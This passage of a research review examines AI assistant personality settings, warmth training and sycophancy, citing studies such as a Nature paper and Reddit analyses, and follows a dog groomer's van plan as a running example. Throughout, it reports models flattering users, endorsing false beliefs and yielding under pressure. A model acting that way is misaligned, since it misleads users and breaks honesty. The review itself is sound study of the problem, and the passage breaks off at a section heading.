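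The studies' designs explain much of the disagreement. Rahman and Desai assigned the assistant's level of expression but only measured how well it matched the user. Most people score near the middle on most traits, so the medium assistant was probably the closest match for most users. They may have rated it well because it was moderate, not because it matched them. Eder and colleagues' experiment is larger and provides better evidence about matching, but it covers only one trait and a short debate. The older studies that Rahman and Desai review also conflict. Some found that people preferred a similar agent, some found that they preferred a complementary one, and some found no difference.

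### Do people choose what serves them?

To choose well, users have to predict what a setting will do. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had people write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot, then compared the traits they expected with a forecast based on persona vectors. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. For example, someone who asks for a supportive chatbot may not expect it to be sycophantic.

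The forecast was based on the model's internal activity, not on the chatbot's actual replies, so the participants may have been less wrong than this suggests. The model, Llama 3.2 3B, was also very small. Some participants saw a diagram of the predicted traits, which increased their trust in the chatbot but didn't change how they revised their prompts.

What people say they want also differs from what they adjust. In the slider study, few participants picked out neuroticism or instability as noticeable or relevant traits, yet these were among the sliders they moved most. They seem to have noticed these traits mainly when something went wrong. Some also complained that the chatbot was rude or unpleasant, even though they had set its personality themselves.

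Ratings can also be a poor guide to how much an assistant changes people's minds. Eder and colleagues' participants rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of that change may be statistical, because people who give a strong opinion once tend to give a milder one when asked again, even without a conversation in between. Still, people who pick the assistant they find most convincing may end up with the one that least often makes them reconsider their opinions.

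Work and personal advice also call for different choices. In Skjuve and colleagues' study, 89 per cent of participants mainly used their assistant for practical help, and 26 per cent also described social uses, such as chatting when bored or asking for mental health advice. A plain style that suits practical help may feel cold in social use. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues expected participants to want a guide for the team problem, because they had to think about their own conduct as leaders, but most chose a polite helper.

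The groomer's decision about the van is both a business and a personal one. Unless she changes her preset each time, the assistant will also use the style she picked for invoices when she asks whether to leave her job.

### Why control is fragile

A setting only helps people who find it, and Skjuve and colleagues' screening suggests that most users never make a lasting change. Those who do can lose its effect without noticing, because saved memories can override a preset. A user who chose Candid, for example, may be getting softer replies months later. Skjuve and colleagues call the risk "pseudo-autonomy", meaning that customisation can make people feel in control of a system that the company still largely controls.

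Companies can also withdraw the control itself, as OpenAI did with Nerdy and GPT-4o. On 11 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to retire custom GPTs across all ChatGPT plans. It had already stopped personal accounts from creating new ones, according to an 18 August help page quoted in a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, most Enterprise customers could no longer create GPTs from 26 October, and OpenAI is due to retire their existing ones on 11 December 2026. Customers with an approved extension, and those in the US government security programme FedRAMP, have until 11 February 2027. People with personal accounts can keep using their existing GPTs until a date that depends on their account.

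When OpenAI retires the model behind a custom GPT, it automatically switches the GPT to a similar current model, so a character could change suddenly even if its instructions stayed the same. But custom GPTs do help keep an assistant's manner consistent, because they don't use saved memories, custom instructions or earlier conversations. OpenAI doesn't say on its GPTs page whether the plugins that replace them will work the same way with memory. If the plugins do use it, a severe accountant that the groomer had built this way could keep its instructions and still be influenced by what she has told ChatGPT about the van.

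## Does a warmer assistant make more mistakes or agree too readily?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to sound warmer. All five then made more factual mistakes and endorsed false beliefs more often. This gives some reason to doubt that a user who sets warmth to More will get the same advice in kinder words, as she presumably expects. But most of the warmth in the study came from training, whereas a menu probably adds it with a line or two of text, and the two methods have different effects.

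### The Nature study

The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and used five models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen 32B and Mistral Small. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style. As described earlier from the study's 2025 preprint, they instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact. They then fine-tuned each model on the warm replies.

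To check that the training had worked, the researchers used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate whether each new reply was more likely to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer. Each model answered 1,625 questions both before and after the training.

| Test | What the model has to do | Average rise in errors after warmth training |
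|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Answer medical exam questions, reworded as if about a relative | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Resist promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | Answer general knowledge questions | 4.9 points |

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but all four averages for plain questions are below 10, so that range must describe particular models or harder conditions.

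The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness. Expressions of anger, happiness or closeness to the model made no significant difference. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Another was a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Here the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In the same analysis, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher even when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so only about four of the 11 points come from sycophancy toward the false belief.

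The dog groomer would meet both conditions if she wrote that she was miserable in her job and sure the van would pay for itself. But the main tests covered only questions with known correct answers, and hers doesn't have one. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

### Was it the warmth?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so the researchers ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama 8B, scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter (734 characters versus 877), but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

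In their most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the three largest models to be cold, using the same conversations but with replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. If fine-tuning alone had caused the warm models' extra mistakes, the cold models should have made more mistakes too.

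Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same collection. They trained one version of each model on warm rewrites of the replies and another on the original replies. Average accuracy on MedQA, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA fell by 5.9 points with the warm replies and 6.3 points with the originals. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was training on casual chat and then testing on exam-style questions.

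The two studies may both be right about the models they tested. Small models seem to lose knowledge easily in any fine-tuning, as Llama 8B did in the *Nature* study, and Shi and colleagues tested only small ones. The unedited replies in their comparison also came from a ChatGPT of 2023 or earlier, and imitating an older model could make a newer one worse whatever its tone. The cold comparison has the opposite problem, because GPT-4o may have improved the replies while making them colder, but it is still the best evidence available for larger models, and it points to warmth as the cause. Fine-tuning a large model on the unedited replies would help show whether that is right.

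### Why kindness might cost accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that people who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or tell white lies. A model trained on human writing may have learned kindness and evasion together, so strengthening one strengthens the other. This would explain how models could become less accurate even though the replies they imitated were supposed to be as accurate as the originals.

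The second explanation is that raters may have rewarded warmth even when it made answers less correct. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong tendency. Further warmth training would then bring out the model's existing tendency.

The result for sad users fits both explanations, since a kind person is most tempted to avoid contradicting someone who is sad. Neither study tested the explanations directly. One test would be to give warmth training to a model that had never learned from raters. If its errors rose just as much, human writing alone could explain the effect. The instruction to validate users' feelings may also have contributed, by training the models to do more than change their tone.

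### Can developers train for both?

Shi and colleagues also trained a model on a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, again with warm answers. Its average accuracy on the same three tests fell by only 0.6 points, so warmth training doesn't have to make a model much worse at answering questions.

The separation was incomplete, however. On a test of counselling replies scored from 1 to 5, the earlier warm training had raised two of the three models' empathy scores by 0.81 and 0.94. The new training raised the same two models' scores by 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered the third's by 0.39. Other measures of empathy gave better results, but the models that kept their accuracy may have done so partly by becoming less warm. All three also lost 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model sticks to what it believes under pressure.

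In another version, the tone depended on the task: firm when the user was wrong, professional for medical questions and warm for emotional ones. This made Llama 8B side with users less often on matters of opinion, but it still did so about 90 per cent of the time.

### Warmth from a prompt or a menu

In the *Nature* study, Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a user can do. They put the warmth instructions in the system prompt of the three largest models instead of training them to be warmer. Accuracy often fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B, both when the user stated a false belief.

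Those instructions tell the model to write as if it were the user's closest friend, which is much stronger than a menu option called "More" suggests. Shi and colleagues compared them with milder prompts on two small models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System prompt | GPT-4o-mini, TruthfulQA | GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | Llama 8B, TruthfulQA | Llama 8B, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
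| No emotional language | 82.0 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 55.0 |
| Light warmth | 82.7 | 76.2 | 74.4 | 56.0 |
| Moderate warmth | 82.3 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 53.0 |
| Extreme warmth | 81.1 | 74.4 | 67.7 | 51.6 |
| Instructions from the *Nature* study | 80.9 | 73.2 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
| Accuracy first, warmth second | 85.3 | 76.6 | 79.9 | 58.6 |

Light warmth (a friendly tone and an occasional "Good question!") did not reduce either model's accuracy on these tests. Stronger warmth lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy a little and Llama's a lot. The last prompt, which allowed warmth but told the model never to let it change a correct answer, did best in every column. It also scored slightly higher for empathy than the prompt that banned emotional language.

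Prompted warmth can still affect how often a model agrees when it is part of a whole character. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They gave each character opinions that ended in a question such as "Don't you agree?" In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed more often, and the correlation was strongest in Llama 8B, at 0.87. But Llama's average sycophancy score was 5 per cent when it played a character and 36 per cent when it didn't, so even a fairly agreeable character could be less sycophantic than the plain assistant.

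It's therefore doubtful that the *Nature* result applies to someone who picks More warmth in ChatGPT. No published test seems to have compared ChatGPT's answers at the two settings. Light warmth in a prompt did no measurable harm, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that making GPT-5 warmer had not made it more sycophantic. But OpenAI trains its models to follow personality instructions, so a short instruction may trigger a manner that the model learned in training. Selecting More probably makes little difference to answers to plain factual questions. The risk is likely to be greater when the user is upset and mistaken, because the *Nature* study found the largest effects in that situation.

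### Does asking for bluntness reduce agreement?

A cool tone alone may not stop an assistant from agreeing too readily. In their first prompt, Shi and colleagues asked for direct, accurate answers and banned pleasantries and supportive commentary. With it, GPT-4o-mini took the user's side on 93 per cent of opinion questions and Llama on 96 per cent, the highest rates among the eight prompts they tried. Putting accuracy first and forbidding agreement with wrong claims lowered the rates to 89 and 77 per cent.

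Explicit instructions had a larger effect on a newer model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used an "objective" prompt to instruct OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to judge claims on their merits, point out problems, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They compared this with no added prompt and with a prompt to put agreement and validation first.

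| Result | Objective | No added prompt | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the user's side in a survey on language research (50% is neutral) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Answers correctly after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Gives more positive feedback on work the user claims to like (50% is neutral) | 65.2% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Validates the user in social situations | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% |
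| Tells both sides of the same conflict that they did nothing wrong | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |

The objective prompt reduced both agreement and favourable feedback. All versions scored similarly on general knowledge questions, at 53 to 54 per cent, when nobody challenged the answers. The prompt helped less with moral conflicts, where the model still absolved both sides in nearly a fifth of cases.

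The objective version's feedback also still depended on what the user thought. When users said they disliked a piece of work, its feedback became more negative in 93 per cent of the comparisons that had a clear result. If the groomer tells an assistant that she no longer likes her plan and it suddenly turns harsh, it may be agreeing with her then too.

Naveed and Fain's prompts changed warmth and agreement together, so we can't tell from them what warmth does by itself. But they suggest that the groomer should describe the conduct she wants as well as the tone. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes wording she could copy, such as "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back." The same message tells the model to treat a user's claims as hypotheses and point out missing evidence.

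### When the correction goes too far

A model that resists pressure to agree should still accept correction when the user is right. Beigi, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025). They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a user's suggestion of the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of these corrections. Models trained with the researchers' own method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 65 to 80 per cent.

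How readily a model should yield when challenged depends on how often the user is right. In an invented example, a user challenges 100 answers, of which 70 were correct. A yielding model abandons 40 per cent of its correct answers and fixes 80 per cent of its wrong ones, so it loses 28 correct answers and gains 24. A stubborn model abandons 10 per cent and fixes 30 per cent, so it does better, losing 7 and gaining 9. But if only 50 of the answers were correct, the yielding model would gain 20 overall and the stubborn one 10. A test that counts only how often a model yields can therefore favour the model that ends up with fewer correct answers.

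Prompts meant to reduce sycophancy can also make a model too hesitant. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added an anti-sycophancy instruction to questions in which the user held a false belief. The instruction often reduced wrong agreement, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without first reasoning at length, about a fifth of the answers that had been correct without the instruction became uncertain. This happened less often with reasoning switched on.

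*Room to Reconsider* (2026) also finds that when a model had to stop before it finished reasoning, anything that made it cave in less also made it correct itself less. With enough room to reason, the two behaviours were no longer linked, and self-correction became the larger effect. A request for brevity might therefore work against a request for frankness if it cuts the reasoning short, though a model that reasons before it writes can still give a short answer.

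In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers should aim for models that selectively resist unsupported pressure while still responding to evidence. Vennemeyer and colleagues found some evidence that this is possible. In their experiments separating agreement from praise, they also compared how a model agrees with true claims and how it agrees with false ones. The two kinds of agreement looked almost identical in the model's early layers but were nearly independent by about the 25th. By altering activations at the later layers, the researchers could make the model agree with more false claims while barely affecting its agreement with true ones.

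These studies all measure whether a model becomes stubborn or hesitant. None of them tests whether a model invents faults in a sound plan when a user demands brutal honesty, which is the kind of overcorrection the groomer would be most likely to notice.

### How current models score

Recent tests measure different things, so their scores don't form a single ranking.

| Date | Model | Measure | Score |
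|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Claude | Sycophantic behaviour in conversations about personal guidance | 9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Replies with excessive praise | 12.0% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Replies with excessive praise | 15.1% |
| June 2026 | Qwen3 30B | Replies with excessive praise | 29.0% |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Replies with excessive praise | 32.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini | Takes the user's side, across three sets of opinion questions | 72–80% |
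| November 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini | Correct answers after repeated challenges | 59.6% |

The November figures are Naveed and Fain's results with no added prompt. The first figure comes from Anthropic's automatic classifier, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison on 3 May. It is an average across real conversations, and the rate varied widely by subject. Anthropic found sycophancy in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships.

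The praise scores are from Vennemeyer and colleagues, who used the excess-praise formula given at the start. They too found large differences between subjects. GPT-5.4 praised users excessively in 54 per cent of replies about moral reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 42 per cent of them, but in only about 1 per cent of replies to economics questions. Models seem to flatter most on subjects without clear right answers. The amount of praise also depended little on the quality of the user's contribution. The contributions that deserved the most praise warranted nearly 200 times as much as those that deserved the least, but GPT-5.4 gave them only about four times as much.

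The order of GPT-5.4 and Claude in the table is unreliable. Human annotators who judged a sample of replies found excessive praise in 17.0 per cent of GPT-5.4's and 18.6 per cent of Claude's. GPT-5.4's overall score of 15.1 per cent is also inconsistent with its breakdown. Its rate was 15.2 per cent for the half of the test messages that ended with "What do you think?" and 7.1 per cent for the rest, which averages 11.2 per cent.

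That short question increased excessive praise in all four models and nearly doubled it in Qwen3, from 20.4 to 37.7 per cent. The groomer might do better to ask what would have to go wrong for the van to lose money.

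## When does praise from a chatbot seem insincere?

Praise can be excessive without sounding that way to the person who receives it. A dog groomer who asks a chatbot about buying a van may take "What a brilliant plan!" as a fair verdict, while a friend reading over her shoulder winces. Social psychologists studied why two people hear the same compliment so differently long before people could ask chatbots for advice.

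### Why the person praised is less suspicious

The psychologist Edward Jones coined the term "ingratiation" for attempts to influence people by becoming more likeable to them. EPFL's *Ingratiation* quotes his definition, "a class of strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other person". The word "illicitly" is important because an ingratiator has to hide the aim. Two of the usual tactics are complimenting the other person and adopting their opinions, which roughly match Sun and Wang's terms "demeanour" and "stance".

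Someone who receives a compliment can conclude either that the speaker means it or that the speaker wants something. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti review studies of salespeople who compliment their customers. Customers tend to like the salesperson in return if they think the compliment is sincere, but it works less well or even backfires if they suspect a motive.

The person praised has a reason to prefer to believe the praise is sincere, since that belief supports their self-esteem. An onlooker gets no such benefit and is freer to question the speaker's motives. But onlookers aren't neutral either. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that onlookers spontaneously compare themselves with the person praised, even when the compliment seems genuine.

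But an obvious motive doesn't always make onlookers suspicious. In Cavazza and Guidetti's first experiment, 63 Italian students read a speech by an invented candidate for a student post. Some versions had an extra sentence praising students in the reader's own department, and others had one praising philosophy students. Readers rated the candidate highest when he praised their own department, and neither kind of praise made him seem more manipulative or hypocritical. In a second experiment, the candidate praised either students or farmers, and both the people he praised and onlookers viewed him more favorably. Everyone knows that candidates want votes, so a motive probably hurts a speaker only when people think of it. One mild sentence in a 250-word speech may not have made readers do so.

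Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* combined the results of earlier studies and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on ratings of a person's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much others liked them. The groomer could therefore like a flattering assistant more without thinking any better of its business sense.

According to a summary by the science education publisher JoVE, effective flatterers avoid vague or excessive praise and choose subjects on which the other person wants approval but lacks confidence. A first business plan is one such subject. According to the summary, they also disagree on minor points so that their agreement on important ones looks sincere.

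The difference between targets of praise and onlookers affects how to interpret research on chatbots. Rehani and colleagues asked people to rate someone else's conversations, so the raters were onlookers. The people who laughed at screenshots of ChatGPT in April 2025 were also onlookers. Both groups may have noticed false praise more readily than the users who received it.

### Computers that flatter

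In an experiment by Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, 41 people worked on a cooperative task with a computer, which gave each of them one of three kinds of feedback:

- sincere praise, which seemed to reflect how well they had done
- flattery, which they knew had nothing to do with how well they had done
- generic feedback

People who were flattered felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more highly than those who received generic feedback. People who were sincerely praised responded much like the flattered group. Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, add that participants thought the flattering computer was as smart as the accurate one, although the researchers had told them that the flattering one could not evaluate their work.

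An experiment with about 14 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The results are therefore stronger evidence that flattery worked better than generic feedback than that flattery worked as well as sincere praise.

*AI's Honey Trap* (Mishra, 2024) describes an experiment Mishra published in 2006. When people evaluate each other, praise for an easy task can hurt because it suggests low expectations, while criticism for failing a hard task can be flattering because it suggests the critic expected more. Mishra had computers give the feedback instead, and participants took it at face value, preferring praise to criticism however easy the task.

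Experience with computers doesn't seem to make people less susceptible to flattery from them. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, report that in their 2004 experiment, flattery from a computer affected experienced users but not inexperienced ones. The experienced users tended to believe the computer, felt better after its praise and judged its performance more favourably. Johnson and Gardner suggest that practice lets people use a computer without much thought, so they react to its words out of social habit. They also say there is very little other evidence linking experience to how people respond.

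### What changes when the speaker is a machine

The most familiar reason to doubt a compliment is that the person giving it may want something, such as a pay rise or a sale. A computer has no such motive. People could still suspect whoever wrote the program, but early users apparently didn't. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes experiments in which a computer taught people some facts and then praised its own teaching. People rated the computer more highly when they answered on that same computer than when they used a second computer or a paper questionnaire. They were in effect being polite to it, though all of them denied this. When the researchers asked whether they had thought about the programmer, they all said no.

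*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions in which many users argued that OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people chatting and paying. Others blamed users themselves or training on human ratings. People who believe the motive is commercial can treat a chatbot's compliment like a salesperson's, and the studies of customers suggest that this would weaken its effect.

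Praise can also lose its value without any motive at all, simply because the assistant praises everyone. Suppose the groomer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her plan is good, and her assistant praises 90 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of weak ones. After it praises hers, she should raise her estimate to 75 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

A user may think her plan is equally likely to be good or weak. If the assistant praises 95 per cent of good plans and 90 per cent of weak ones, possibly in identical words, its praise should raise her estimate that the plan is good only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

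She can't easily find out which kind of assistant she has. Mishra points out that, unlike people who watch the same television programme, people who talk to an AI have no shared experience to compare. The groomer sees only the praise for her own plan. If a friend shows her the same words about a much worse plan, she briefly sees the praise as an onlooker would, and the compliment may seem less sincere from then on.

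### Compliments and agreement together

Sun and Wang tested what happens when a chatbot both compliments people and takes their side. They recruited 250 US adults and analysed the 224 who completed the study and passed its checks. Each person talked to a version of GPT-4o about self-driving cars for an average of about six minutes. They chose this topic because opinion was split in a preliminary survey, with 45 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against.

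Every conversation began with a neutral overview and a question about the person's own view. The adaptive versions then took the person's side, giving supporters the benefits and playing down the concerns, and giving sceptics only the limitations and risks. The consistent versions kept presenting both sides whatever the person thought. Half of each kind were complimentary, with a warm tone and plenty of praise, and half were neutral, with a professional tone and no praise. The researchers randomly assigned people to these four combinations.

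Afterwards, participants rated three statements, including that the messages seemed insincere and that the agent was pretending in order to please its users. Sun and Wang reversed the ratings, so a higher score out of 7 means greater perceived authenticity.

| Demeanour | Took the user's side | Gave both sides | Effect of taking the user's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
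| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

Taking the user's side made the complimentary agent seem less authentic and the neutral agent seem more authentic. These effects nearly cancel out, so an analysis that ignored demeanour would have missed this statistical interaction.

The effect of agreement differs by 0.86 points between the neutral and complimentary agents (p = 0.033). Each effect on its own is less certain. Sun and Wang describe the complimentary agent's loss as significant, but their standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.09 for the loss and 0.19 for the neutral agent's gain. They have better evidence that demeanour changes the effect of agreement than that agreement helps a neutral agent or harms a complimentary one.

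Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasing signal but start to see a strategy when several appear together. Participants' comments fit this. Twenty-six people who talked to the complimentary, adaptive agent expressed scepticism, nearly half of that group if the four groups were equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man". A man whose neutral agent had been instructed to agree with him attributed the agreement to his own good points, writing, "I don't think it was doing so because it is programmed to".

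Nass and Yen report an older experiment in which people liked a computer more if its personality changed to match theirs than if it had matched from the start. They think people took the change as unspoken praise. Like Sun and Wang's neutral agent, this computer could please people without complimenting them.

The complimentary agent that gave both sides resembles the skilled ingratiator who sometimes disagrees. Thirteen participants said they appreciated an agent that acknowledged their view and also challenged it. Doing both can also be honest, as in the warm answer about the groomer's van.

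### Did the loss of authenticity reduce trust?

Sun and Wang say in their abstract that taking the user's side reduced trust in the complimentary agent. They base this on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case authenticity. The analysis multiplies the change in authenticity by the change in trust that goes with each point of authenticity. For the complimentary agent compared with the neutral one, the estimated effect was −0.16 for trust in competence (95 per cent confidence interval −0.37 to −0.01), −0.14 for emotional trust and −0.12 for intention to keep using the agent.

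These effects are tiny. If Sun and Wang coded their groups as 0 and 1, as is usual, each additional point of authenticity was associated with about 0.16 / 0.86 = 0.19 more points of trust in competence. Through its effect on authenticity, taking the user's side therefore lowered trust in the complimentary agent by about 0.09 points and raised trust in the neutral one by about 0.07. Trust scores had a standard deviation of 1.42, so neither change is likely to matter much in practice.

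Other effects favoured the agreeable flatterer. Taking the user's side reduced reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them, and this was associated with a gain of 0.25 points in trust in competence. Compliments made people feel more as though they were dealing with someone, which was associated with a gain of 0.16 points. These figures come from separate analyses, so their sum would be misleading, but each is larger than the loss through authenticity. People can find an agent insincere and still trust it, and that may have happened here, but Sun and Wang don't report average trust scores for the four groups.

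The direction of causation is also uncertain, because participants rated authenticity and trust in the same session. Someone who distrusted the agent for another reason, such as a weak argument, might then have called it insincere.

The experiment has other limits:

- It covered only one topic, and political beliefs generally influence opinions on self-driving cars less than on more divisive subjects. The agents also praised opinions and not work, and nobody had savings at stake.
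- The neutral agents were more formal as well as less complimentary, so formality may explain part of the result.
- People barely noticed the difference in demeanour. On a scale that included "warm" and "complimentary", the complimentary agents scored 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81. The gap had been 0.70 in a preliminary test.
- The interaction explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in authenticity, much less than the medium-sized effect the researchers had planned for. A larger experiment could easily find a different effect.

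Still, among people who talked to the neutral agent that took their side, 72.9 per cent kept or strengthened their original opinion, compared with 57 to 68 per cent in the other groups. This is only a hint, because attitudes hardly moved overall. But if it holds up, insincere praise is harder to spot in a neutral tone, and the groomer is more likely to see through "What a brilliant plan!" than through "The plan is viable."

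### How ChatGPT users catch flattery

Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments written on the forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. They read some of these closely to find themes, then used lists of words to estimate how common each theme was. Users described several ways of checking whether ChatGPT was just trying to please them.

Some users submitted ideas they knew to be bad. One person who used ChatGPT for a start-up proposed weak business logic, and ChatGPT supported the proposals anyway. Others pretended to be someone else, or repeated a question with the opposite leaning and got the opposite answer. Many compared ChatGPT with other assistants, earlier versions, books or search results.

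Submitting a bad idea is probably the best of these tests, because the user already knows what an honest answer would be. Reversing one's position can show that the chatbot's answer follows the user's view, but not which answer is right. Comparing assistants is a weaker test, since both may share a habit of flattery, and the harsher one isn't necessarily more honest. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so a single contradiction could be chance.

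The groomer could combine two of these tests. In one temporary chat, she could say a friend wrote the plan and she hopes to talk him out of it. In another, she could say she hopes to encourage him. If the assistant finds the same faults both times, she has some reason to believe its criticism.

About 8 per cent of the discussions concerned prompts or custom instructions for reducing sycophancy. Users told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, asked it what they were overlooking, or worded questions so as not to reveal the answer they hoped for. One advised telling the assistant what to do, because it seemed to fixate on whatever users told it to avoid. Another found that replacing "You are" with "Be" in the instructions made ChatGPT sound like Amazon's Alexa. These are individual experiences, and the study didn't test whether the remedies worked.

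Some users responded in other ways. One had learned to skim past the compliments to the content. Another had switched to Grok and liked it better after Grok called an offensive joke rude, though this is evidence of bluntness, not accuracy. A few had stopped talking to AI about personal matters.

### Why some people value it

The researchers estimated that 9.96 per cent of the Reddit discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.46 per cent expressed serious concerns. People who valued sycophancy were often coping with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the acceptance that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers thought essential to therapy.

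Some of what they valued may not have been flattery. A mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling people that asking for help had taken courage, instead of calling them wonderful. That compliment is about something specific the person did, and it may well be deserved. Rogers's idea also concerns accepting the person, which a therapist can do while doubting a plan. The researchers' categories don't separate this kind of support from empty praise.

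People reported that sycophancy had created a problem of trust in only 1.29 per cent of the discussions, or roughly 1,860 if that is a share of all the posts and comments. The other discussions didn't necessarily express trust in ChatGPT. Many may have had nothing to do with flattery, because the 73 search terms included "letter", "press" and "conversation", and the word lists would have missed people who described their distrust in unexpected ways.

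One user complained that ChatGPT said they were correct whenever they objected, even though they weren't always right, which made its assessments useless to them. Another had been sure that a project would succeed, partly because ChatGPT had praised it. This user lost all motivation and abandoned the project after learning how readily ChatGPT pleased people. Their confidence in the project, as well as in ChatGPT, had apparently depended on the praise.

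### Which cues make praise seem false?

The experiments and the Reddit discussions suggest seven cues that can make praise seem insincere, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. In the table, "reported" means that people named the cue themselves, but no experiment isolated its effect.

| Cue | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliments combined with agreement | Tested | Lowered authenticity in Sun and Wang's experiment, but the effect was small and uncertain |
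| An evident motive | Tested with salespeople; reported for chatbots | Suspicious customers respond less well to compliments; Reddit users blame OpenAI's business interests |
| Repetition | Reported | Reddit users complain that every reply opens with praise |
| Excess | Reported | Reddit users notice words such as "phenomenal"; people rating other users' chats also associate obsequiousness with sycophancy |
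| Mismatch with the work | Tested with simple computers; reported for chatbots | Mishra's participants welcomed praise for easy tasks; Reddit users distrust praise for ideas they know are bad |
| Reversal under pressure | Reported; a milder form tested | Reddit users distrust an assistant that always gives in; Sun and Wang's neutral agent seemed more authentic when it took the user's side |
| Lack of substance | Reported | Ten of Sun and Wang's participants complained that an agreeable agent added little to the discussion |

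The apparent conflict over reversal may be due to how often it happens. Sun and Wang's agent shifted only once, from a balanced overview to agreeing with the user, which could look like a response to a good argument. The Reddit users had seen ChatGPT give in repeatedly, including when the users were wrong.

The effect of repeated praise would be easy to test. Researchers could give three groups the same chatbot answers for two weeks, with praise in a tenth, half or all of them, and ask about authenticity every day. If Kelsey Piper's guess about the April 2025 update is right, the group that got constant praise would like it at first and then turn against it, which a six-minute conversation is too short to show.

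Praise that doesn't match the quality of the work is harder to notice than repeated praise, because the user has to know how good the work is. Even knowing may not be enough, since Mishra's participants presumably could tell that a task was easy and still enjoyed the praise. The groomer is a poor judge of business plans but knows a lot about dogs, so she could test the assistant by describing a bad way to clip a poodle, saying she is proud of it, and seeing whether the assistant calls that brilliant too.

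## Does flattery raise or lower trust and reliance?

People trust an assistant that takes their side in a personal quarrel somewhat more than one that tells them they were wrong. On factual questions, people tend to lose trust in an assistant that agrees with whatever they say, especially once they see the right answers. Praise without agreement seems to change little. The experiments used different tasks, different kinds of flattery and different comparison conditions, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their findings.

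### How often models take the user's side

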